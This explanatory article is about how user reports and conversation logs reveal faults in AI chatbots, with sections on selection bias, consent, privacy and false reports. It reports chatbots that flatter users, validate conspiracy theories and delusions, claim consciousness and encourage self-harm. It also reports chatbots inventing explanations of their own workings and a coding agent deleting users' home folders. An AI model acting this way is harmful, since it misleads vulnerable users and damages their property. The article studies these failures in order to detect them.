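# Pooling users' observations of AI behaviour: consent, privacy, false positives and selection bias

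## What does it mean to pool users' observations of an AI model?

Pooling users' observations of an AI model means collecting what many people have noticed about its behaviour, so that someone can look for patterns and report them to the company that makes the model. A user might notice, for example, that the model has begun to flatter her or that it forgets what she told it an hour ago. Most such observations go no further than the person who made them. Developers test their models before release, but no set of tests covers everything that hundreds of millions of people do with a chatbot, and pooled observations can reveal some of what the tests missed. Pooling also gathers records of what people told a machine in private, so it raises questions of consent and privacy as well as statistical ones.

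### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe more serious cases, in which the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. This fault is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's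 first account, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable".

OpenAI's own measurements had suggested the opposite, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Results from offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did those from the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in that test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The update also added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

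The doubts came from expert testers, staff who talk at length with each candidate model to judge how it comes across. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good scores from other tests, and it launched the model. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

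OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the failure on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

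Users caught what the tests missed, but their feedback included approval as well as complaints. A thumbs-up rates one answer, seconds after the user reads it, while the complaints were about a habit that becomes visible over many answers. The complaints did not catch everything. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. In March the company's leaders had already received a run of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These happy emails were early evidence of a fault, though the people who wrote them did not see it as one.

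### Reports and log analysis

Observations enter a pool through reports or log analysis. A report is an observation that a user, or someone close to the user, deliberately submits. Log analysis is the study of stored conversations that users did not submit as reports.

The great advantage of log analysis is that the analyst knows how many conversations there were. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025, using Clio, Anthropic's tool for classifying and summarising chats in bulk. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that were not really their own. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Complaints alone cannot provide such a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations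 led to no complaint.

Logs also contain faults that the affected users would never report. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs that the model confirmed, and had acted on them, kept believing them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than usual, so anyone reading only the ratings would have counted them as successes.

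But a transcript records only what was said in the chat. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so they could not detect dependence that grew over months. They also could not count people who followed the model's advice and regretted it but never came back to say so, which is why they treat their count of actual harm as a likely lower bound. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that analysts cannot tell for certain from a chat what the user intended or what happened afterwards. The findings also depend on what analysts look for. In the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was searching its chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

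A report can include information that the transcript lacks, such as what the reporter expected, what she did next and how the model behaved last month. The reporter need not have taken part in the chat. In one example from Dai and colleagues, a person reports that the model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. But reports depend on somebody noticing the behaviour, minding it and knowing where to send the complaint.

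Some observations fall between the two routes: a user tells the chatbot mid-conversation that it has got something wrong, and the remark stays in the log without anyone submitting it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether such remarks are useful. A model revised faulty answers twice, once with the user's remark in view and once without, and a second, stronger model judged which revision was better or declared a tie. In the real conversations where only the revision informed by the remark had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for one revising model and 54% for the other. These figures are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. In a cleaner experiment, with errors planted by the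 experimenters, the judge did better, at 55% and 81%. It still missed many corrections, which is a reason to doubt that a developer could do without users' remarks and have a model grade the logs instead.

The routes work best in combination. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff began checking its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked them to include those words. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's traffic had risen by 175%. Some months later, users and staff noticed even more mentions of these creatures. Another count showed that one optional personality, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which led OpenAI to a reward signal used in training that personality.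 No user could have worked this out from their own chats, and it is hard to imagine anyone counting uses of "goblin" before somebody had noticed the word.

Reports can also give engineers access they otherwise lack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that the company's privacy controls limit when engineers may open conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. Those controls slowed the search for the bugs users were complaining about.

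### The ordinary channels

The most familiar way to collect users' observations is the pair of thumbs under a chatbot's answer, often followed by a short form. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products and found that 8 had no feedback channel and few let users comment on a whole chat. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, drew on a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users to argue that the buttons encourage quick, individual remarks about performance and discourage users from discussing their observations with one another. This kind of feedback is poorly suited to reporting sycophancy, which can develop over several answers without any one of them being bad enough to get a thumbs-down.

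Public posts allow discussion, and they were the channel that mattered in April 2025. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts worked as a crude tally, showing OpenAI that many people had the same problem. But posts spread because they are funny or alarming, so a dull fault that affects a small group will not spread. Dai and colleagues contrast the episode with Reddit threads from about the same time, which described people falling into "spiritual delusions" with ChatGPT and brought no comparable response. They think the weaker tally on Reddit may be part of the reason. Probably the more important reason, which they also give, is that OpenAI could fix the sudden flattery with a rollback but had no such remedy for delusions that had built up over weeks.

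Incident databases collect accounts of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. In surveys and interviews, the researcher chooses whom to ask and can reach people who would never have filed a report. Before the problems with GPT-4o, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, a pattern that any one user could hardly have observed.

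A community can also run its own reporting channel. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a browser extension for this. In a two-week trial, 26 college students used it to file 206 reports on ChatGPT, about eight each, though they may have filed more because they knew someone was waiting for their reports.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues have tried to define a proper system for this, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It involves three parties and three steps.

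The first party is the evaluated system, the model or product that the reports are about. The second is the affected population, everyone entitled to report. For ChatGPT, that could mean its users and their families. For a loan-approval algorithm, it would be the applicants, who never use the software themselves. The third is the administrator, which collects and interprets the reports and may be the developer, a client organisation or an outside body. A developer knows when each update went out and can change the model, but it can also ignore or conceal what it learns. An outside body can involve the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain.

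The steps are reporting, aggregation and action. People report specific experiences with the system. The administrator interprets these reports together, over time, to describe how the system behaves. Some possible findings are tied to a response, which the administrator carries out if the reports come to show a certain pattern. In one of the paper's examples, clinicians at a hospital report mistakes made by an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. If the reports show that it tends to go wrong when a patient has to take medication on a schedule, the hospital can tell the manufacturer and warn its own staff. The framework borrows from older schemes such as VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination, where the signal is an unusual frequency of reports and no single report counts for much.

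A single report is weak evidence of how a model behaves, in part because language models choose each word partly at random, so two people can ask the same question and get a good answer and a bad one. A fault may also affect only some users. One of the bugs in Anthropic's postmortem at first sent only 0.8% of requests to one of its models to the wrong servers. By the worst hour, more than three weeks later, the share had reached 16%, and some users were complaining while others noticed nothing wrong. Early on, the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones that any product gets. Other faults can be seen only by comparing many cases. A rejected loan applicant cannot tell from her own letter whether the bank's algorithm turns down people like her more often than others with the same finances.

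A single report may be enough if it contains a prompt that reliably produces the fault, since anyone can repeat it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in the company's programming tool in the spring of 2026. The company says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. It credits the eventual fixes to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

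The definition excludes several things that look like pools. Incident databases have no single evaluated system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which is informative about the police but hardly at all about how the software behaves. Aggregating such entries produces a count of news events by type. Bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws, do concern one system, but the company typically fixes each flaw as it is reported, without aggregating the reports. Clio is also excluded, because it draws on all chats rather than those somebody chose to submit. A pool in the broader sense, meaning any collection of reports or conversations from which someone draws patterns, can include what Clio gathers.

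For now the framework is mostly a proposal. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI, and they support their claim that aggregation leads to action with only a few examples, most of them from other fields.

### Four terms and one example

Suppose a woman called Ilse looks after her father and talks to a chatbot about it most evenings. After an update, she feels that the chatbot has started agreeing with everything. It has just called her plan to move her father into her flat "wonderful". She presses the report button and sends the conversation with her report.

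Her report may be a false positive, a report of a fault that doesn't exist. The chatbot may have remembered that she asked it in the spring to be more encouraging, or the plan may be a good one.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in a pool differ from those outside it in a way that matters to the question. Suppose 300 people report flattery after the same update: 240 who, like Ilse, talk to the chatbot about their lives, and 60 programmers. The reporting rate, the share of a group that submits a report, may differ between the two groups. If one in a hundred of the flattered people in the first group sent a report, and only one in a thousand of the flattered programmers did, then the 240 reports represent 24,000 people and the 60 represent 60,000. In that case the flattery affected more programmers, even though most of the reports came from the other group.

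Consent is agreement by someone who knows what will happen to what they share and is free to refuse. Ilse agreed to some use of her conversation when she pressed the button, because she wanted the flattery fixed. That doesn't mean she agreed to let contractors read about her evenings or to have the conversation used to train the next model. Her father, whose illness fills half the transcript, didn't agree to any use of it.

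De-identification is the removal of names and other identifying details from a record. The administrator deletes Ilse's name, her father's name and the street. The record still describes a retired lighthouse keeper who has a rare nerve disease and a daughter teaching at the village school, and a neighbour could identify them in about a minute. Linking a record back to a person in this way is called re-identification. Automatic removal can also miss identifying details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Clio has a model check every cluster summary (a short machine-written description of a group of similar conversations) for personal details that earlier steps missed.

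The administrator could also delete the mentions of the disease and the lighthouse, but then an analyst could no longer judge whether the plan was wonderful, and so whether Ilse's report was a false positive. Or the administrator could ask for consent much more carefully, spelling out every use. Some people with very private conversations would then back out, leaving programmers even more overrepresented in the pool. Each protection changes what analysts can learn from the pool, so the ethical and statistical conditions have to be worked out together.

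Anyone who pools users' observations has to establish who is in the pool, whether its contents are true, whether the people in it agreed to be included, and whether they are safe.

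## Which users and which relationships with a model produce reports?

Whether people report an experience with a chatbot depends on the kind of harm, who they are and how they use the model, so reports are far from a random sample of users' experiences. Someone who asks for a recipe once a month notices different things from someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year, and the two have different reasons for not reporting what they notice.

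### From an event to a report

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how harms get into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise it as a failure of an AI system. A record has to exist, survive and reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. A pool of users' reports has much the same filters, except that the administrator's decision whether to accept a report replaces the last two.

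Slow harms tend to go unreported because users don't detect them. Users can easily tell when a chatbot insults them, but if it agrees with them slightly more each month, there is no single event to notice. Some harms are invisible to everyone they affect. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, where the lender eventually replaces the model and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

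Next, somebody has to blame the AI, so harms with another plausible cause can easily go unreported. A man who fell out with his brother after following a chatbot's advice may blame his brother or himself. A woman who has seen less of her friends since she began talking to a companion app may attribute it to her new job.

The record then has to survive. Both users and companies delete chats, and the evidence of a gradual change in tone may be spread over hundreds of them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time and user-rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to look back over a year. They could not examine old unrated conversations, even if something had gone wrong in them.

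Whether a harm gets reported depends as much on the person as on the harm. Reporting takes time, some confidence and an idea of where to write, and it may mean showing a stranger something embarrassing. Mengesha and colleagues consider vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims the most likely to get their reports through. Institutions can also have reasons to stay silent, as when a government suppresses news of a terrorism-related incident to protect national security.

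Researchers can exclude even a detailed and honest report because of its language or file format. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They left out eight non-English logs and others that were hard to process, such as image files.

The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another kind has a 40% chance. About 26% of the first kind will reach the database but only 0.4% of the second, so a twofold difference at each filter becomes a 64-fold difference in the share recorded. These percentages are invented, since Mengesha and colleagues rank harms by their odds of inclusion but give no figures for the filters.

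Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, one of the two they searched, had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only 6 of those 12 were about individual people. They used OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations in 2025. They conclude that harm of this sort is too diffuse, private or personal for individual reporting to capture, and that it calls for surveys and data from the companies.

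### Occasional use and daily work

An occasional user can spot an obvious failure, such as an answer that makes no sense or an invented fact about her home town. She will probably miss a change in the model, because she has no clear memory of how it behaved before. Users' expectations of a model grow as they use it. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Among the posts that asked for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. The people posting had changed over that period, but it makes sense that a user needs some idea of what to expect before she can be disappointed.

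Occasional users are also likely to miss errors on subjects they know little about. The first person to notice may be someone they pass the answer to, such as a teacher or colleague.

People who use a model for work every day have a better basis for comparison because they give it similar tasks week after week. They can also often spot its mistakes, such as when code doesn't compile or a total doesn't add up. These users supplied the reproducible examples that helped Anthropic find the faults in its programming tool in the spring of 2026.

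Users rarely press rating buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations contained any rating. Nam and colleagues think the developers had too little motivation to interrupt their work.

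The same developers expressed much of their dissatisfaction in their next instruction to the assistant instead of in a rating. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each follow-up prompt, and it labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. In a sample that two of the researchers also labelled, the model agreed with them 75% of the time.

Some dissatisfied users leave. Developers whose prompts were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15, and many things besides annoyance could explain it. Someone who has given up on a tool has little reason to help improve it, and a pool that draws only on current users will miss whatever drove the others away.

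Daily users are likely to miss wrong answers that look right. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect reply. A code reviewer may catch the error, or a customer may run into it months later, but neither will necessarily know that a model wrote the faulty line.

Ratings have been far more common elsewhere. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 19% of conversations contained at least one such rating. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa that had 160,210 conversations of three or more turns in one month. At the end of each conversation, Alexa asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, and 43% of the conversations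 received a rating.

These products differ too much for a strict comparison. But people trying out a chatbot probably have more patience for rating it than people with a job to finish, and a direct question at the end of a chat is harder to ignore than a small button. Feedback with a higher response rate can still miss important faults. Users of Meta's chatbot mostly gave a thumbs-down to nonsensical or off-topic replies, and seldom to inappropriate ones. Alexa's question was about enjoyment, so a flattering chatbot could score very well.

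Certain faults are also rare in conversations about work. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, about 40% of which were about software development. Fewer than 1% of the software conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A pool of reports mostly from programmers would therefore contain few observations of this problem, even if they reported every case.

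### Companionship and emotional support

The forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after ChatGPT was released, so it holds a long public record of what users thought worth mentioning. Dai, who also led the work on aggregated individual reporting, worked with colleagues to collect 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from December 2022 to November 2025. They left out deleted posts, very short posts and posts with fewer than two comments.

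The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds recurring themes without being told what to look for, to describe the posts in terms of 128 themes. A language model named the themes. The researchers discarded those that were too generic, too rare or irrelevant, then had the language model label every post for the remaining 86 so that they could track each theme's share of the forum over time.

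Posts about particular applications, such as programming, became less common as the novelty wore off, but posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. For both themes, the best-fitting turning point was 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. However, the method only allowed turning points on the dates of twelve major releases, and OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT's memory feature a few weeks before GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise.

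They also tested how early someone watching the forum could have spotted it. Their monitoring method takes in posts day by day and tests whether a theme has grown more than 5% above its earlier level. Checking a trend every day with an ordinary statistical test will eventually produce a false alarm, so they used tests designed for continuous checking and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%. For the therapy theme, the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o.

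That date is a best case, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they chose to watch the therapy theme. When they used themes learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert. The October alert depended on themes the system relearned in April 2024. An alert for posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, but hardly anyone would have seen gratitude as a warning sign. OpenAI was also at least partly aware of the issue, since the safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024 had a section on emotional reliance.

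ChatGPT usage figures seem to contradict the forum. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduces a study of 1.5 million conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites this figure and calls it a myth that AI is becoming our therapist and companion.

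But the two studies measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of messages. If a woman sends 200 messages a week about spreadsheets and four about her divorce, about 2% of her messages are about the divorce, even if those four matter more to her than all the others. And 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is still nearly 48 million. The forum figures are shares of posts, and people tend to post about things that are new to them or that they feel strongly about. Few would post about a spreadsheet formula that worked. None of these figures is a count of people, so they can't establish how many users depend on ChatGPT emotionally.

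The difference became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had a cooler tone. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts on the forum expressed anger at a version of the product, protested at the removal of GPT-4o or mourned lost conversations. At least 406 of them, about 30%, involved emotional engagement, although this kind of use made up about 2% of messages.

The forum has its own biases. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people with AI partners may prefer to post in their own forums. But the trend doesn't seem to come from a few enthusiasts, since around half of each day's posts were by people posting on the forum for the first time.

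The posts also suggest that people in these relationships are more likely than other users to report that a chatbot has got worse. A recent decline in quality was mentioned in 6.6% of posts about companionship, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of those about therapy. Companion users know their chatbot's manner well and may notice within a day a shift in tone that no test was designed to measure. Sharma and colleagues report that some of the most attached users in the Claude data kept "memory files" and relationship histories to preserve the chatbot's identity between sessions.

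Companion users are less reliable judges of whether a change in a model was for the worse. If a developer makes the model less flattering, a companion user may experience the repair as the loss of a friend and report it as a fault. She may also miss how the relationship is affecting the rest of her life. A partner or close friend could see that more easily, but would know little about what the chatbot had said.

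People who use a chatbot as a therapist are mostly a different group from those who use one as a companion. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. Stories of how ChatGPT had helped made up 20% of therapy posts, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Privacy concerns appeared about twice as often in therapy posts as in the average post, but rarely in companionship posts. People who use the model for therapy may therefore be especially reluctant to send in a transcript.

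### Long exploratory conversations

Some users spend weeks with a chatbot on one large idea, such as a new theory of physics or the question of whether the chatbot is conscious. They can observe behaviour that appears only after hundreds of exchanges, which a five-exchange test would miss. But such a long conversation may also change the user's sense of what a reasonable answer looks like.

Sharma and colleagues provide good evidence of this from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-ups was unusually high in three kinds of conversation: those that could distort the user's beliefs; those where the user handed moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether her boyfriend was a bad person; and those where she let it take personal decisions and actions for her, such as writing the message that ended the relationship.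 The researchers call all three risks disempowerment potential.

The pattern changed in conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still better than average where users had adopted false beliefs, but much worse where they had acted on the chatbot's judgment or sent its words as their own. The signs of harm in the latter cases often included regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards "it wasn't me". People gave bad ratings to harm they had recognised, and a false belief is hard to recognise while you still hold it.

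These ratings are limited evidence because each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sober reply. The people who rate may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose sharply around June 2025. One possible explanation is that better models make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people press the button to complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the ratings. Pooled ratings could therefore appear to show a growing problem when only the mix of raters had changed. Sharma and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise came from such a change.

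Moore and colleagues looked for people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they ran a survey in which volunteers could upload their chat logs, and advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred people. The researchers obtained 19 usable logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Only four participants gave any details about themselves.

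A language model labelled each message using 28 categories the team had developed by reading the logs. On a test sample, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbots described themselves as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 70% of their messages were sycophantic in some way. All 19 users had expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot.

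Researchers can use such long logs to study how a conversation develops. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user had expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so itself within the next three messages. These are correlations, and someone falling in love with a chatbot would presumably keep talking anyway. But a developer who tests one reply at a time cannot see the pattern.

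Moore and colleagues' sample included only people who had come to see their experience as harmful, or whose experience someone close to them saw that way. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study can therefore describe what happens in a delusional spiral but not how common such spirals are. Even the spirals it describes may not be typical, because people who still believe what the chatbot told them would have no reason to answer an advertisement about harm. In the Claude data, most of the people who had acted on a false belief still believed it.

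People in the middle of a spiral sometimes contact outsiders, though not to report a fault. Two of the 19 felt they had to share their discoveries with authorities such as scientific institutions or the media. A physicist who receives several theories of everything in a month, each written with a chatbot's help, might be among the first to suspect a pattern.

Even a user who realises that a chatbot misled him may not want to report it. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues decided that the chatbot had not known it was lying, and told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

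### Mental health crises

Someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis is often the only person who sees its reply, and she will rarely think of reporting it. She can tell whether the reply made her feel heard, but its safety is much harder for her to judge. She could easily feel comforted by a reply that acknowledged her pain but did nothing to keep her safe. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56%. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

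Reports about crises therefore often have to come from other people. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied the log. Clinicians can also supply reports. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which identified 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Neither source is likely to report many near misses. A family may search their son's account for an explanation after he dies, but if he instead puts the phone down and goes to bed, they will probably never know there was anything to look for. Some patients also hide their worst symptoms from their clinicians.

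Some users have nobody to report on their behalf. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or explicitly rejected by the user. If the chatbot fails one of these people, the stored conversation may be the only evidence.

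## How is a mistaken report told from a real fault?

A report that gets through may still be wrong, and the person who sent it can rarely find out. She sees her own conversations but not the servers, settings and hidden instructions behind them. The administrator can see more of the system but wasn't there when the behaviour occurred.

### Kinds of mistaken report

Some reports describe only bad luck. A model's answers are partly random, so their quality varies even when nobody has changed anything. Suppose a model fails one task in ten. If a million people each give it five tasks, about ten of them will see all five fail and reasonably think something has broken.

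Other reports blame the model for a change in its instructions or settings. Ilse, the carer in the earlier example, would be doing this if she had forgotten her own request for encouragement. When the company changes a setting for everyone, such a report can still point to a real fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts that on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because the screen seemed to freeze while the model worked on long problems. On 16 April, Anthropic explains, it told the model to be less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made the code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so users who complained that it had got worse were mistaken about the cause,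 but they had noticed a real fault in the product that tests of the bare model would not have found.

People can also take role-play literally. A mother who reads that a chatbot is "sitting next to" her son may not know that the two have been writing a story. Software can make the same mistake. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find replies in which the companion app Replika claimed to have a physical body. The model flagged 26.7% of the replies it checked. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. Asterisks are the usual way to mark stage directions in role-play, so some of the flagged replies may have been fiction. The researchers would need more human labelling to know how many of the flags were mistakes.

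Chatbots also give false accounts of themselves. In one conversation that Akpinar and colleagues found, a chatbot said it used to have an account on Roblox, a gaming platform. Few people would believe that, but a user who asks why the answers have got worse may well believe a chatbot that tells her its developer has cut its computing budget. A model doesn't normally have access to such decisions, and it generates the explanation as it would any other text. Her report may therefore quote the chatbot accurately without being evidence about the budget.

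Finally, a reporter may describe a real fault but explain it wrongly, since the cause is usually what she is least able to know. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed experts a draft form that asked what had produced the flaw, such as the training data or the system prompt. Some academics among them pointed out that an outsider often can't tell. Such a report isn't a false positive, because the fault exists. Someone who disproves the explanation still has to test the observation.

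A few reports are insincere, as people may invent a fault to collect a bounty, hurt a competitor or amuse themselves. Coordinated reports are harder to judge, because people who agree to complain together may all be sincere. Identical wording and a burst of messages within an hour could come from a hoax, but also from a popular post that helped thousands of people recognise a real problem. It seems safest to treat such a batch as one lead and test its content. A reporter's motive matters when the administrator has only the reporter's word, but not when the administrator can reproduce the fault. If a competitor submits a prompt that makes a model reveal private addresses, the administrator can run the prompt to check.

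### Checking a report

The first check is whether the report is complete enough to use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, in the one OpenAI uses for security flaws, to 53, in one from the research organisation MITRE. Developers said they needed the exact model version, the user's location, and whether she had reached the model through its website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the systems had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box. Developers also wanted a session identifier to find the conversation in their logs.

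Asking more questions produces better reports but fewer of them. Longpre and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, that requires 6 fields and offers up to 30. It shows people only the fields that fit their earlier answers, and it lets them answer "unknown" so they don't have to guess. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up checking. A report button inside the chatbot could attach the version and settings automatically, so ordinary users wouldn't be asked the questions they are least able to answer.

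Next, someone tries to reproduce the fault on the same version with the same settings. Success is strong evidence that the report is right, but failure is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the fault may be rare. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sometimes reproduction is impossible, because the developer has withdrawn the version or because the behaviour depends on months of remembered conversation.

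A reviewer who has reproduced a fault still needs a control, such as the previous version of the model, to find out when the fault began or what caused it. Suppose the reviewer puts Ilse's question to the new and old versions 100 times each and shuffles the answers, so that the people judging them don't know which version wrote which. If 80 of the new answers and 40 of the old ones praise her plan without reservation, the update probably made the chatbot more flattering. If the count is 80 for both, the chatbot does flatter her, but she is wrong to blame the update. The reviewer can then remove her old request for encouragement and run the test again. If the praise disappears, her own setting caused it.

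A search for similar reports can reveal conditions that no single reporter would have identified. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. A handful is enough to take seriously when the damage is this severe. Most of the deletions happened when people ran Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with full access to their computer and without the usual protections. The model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake.

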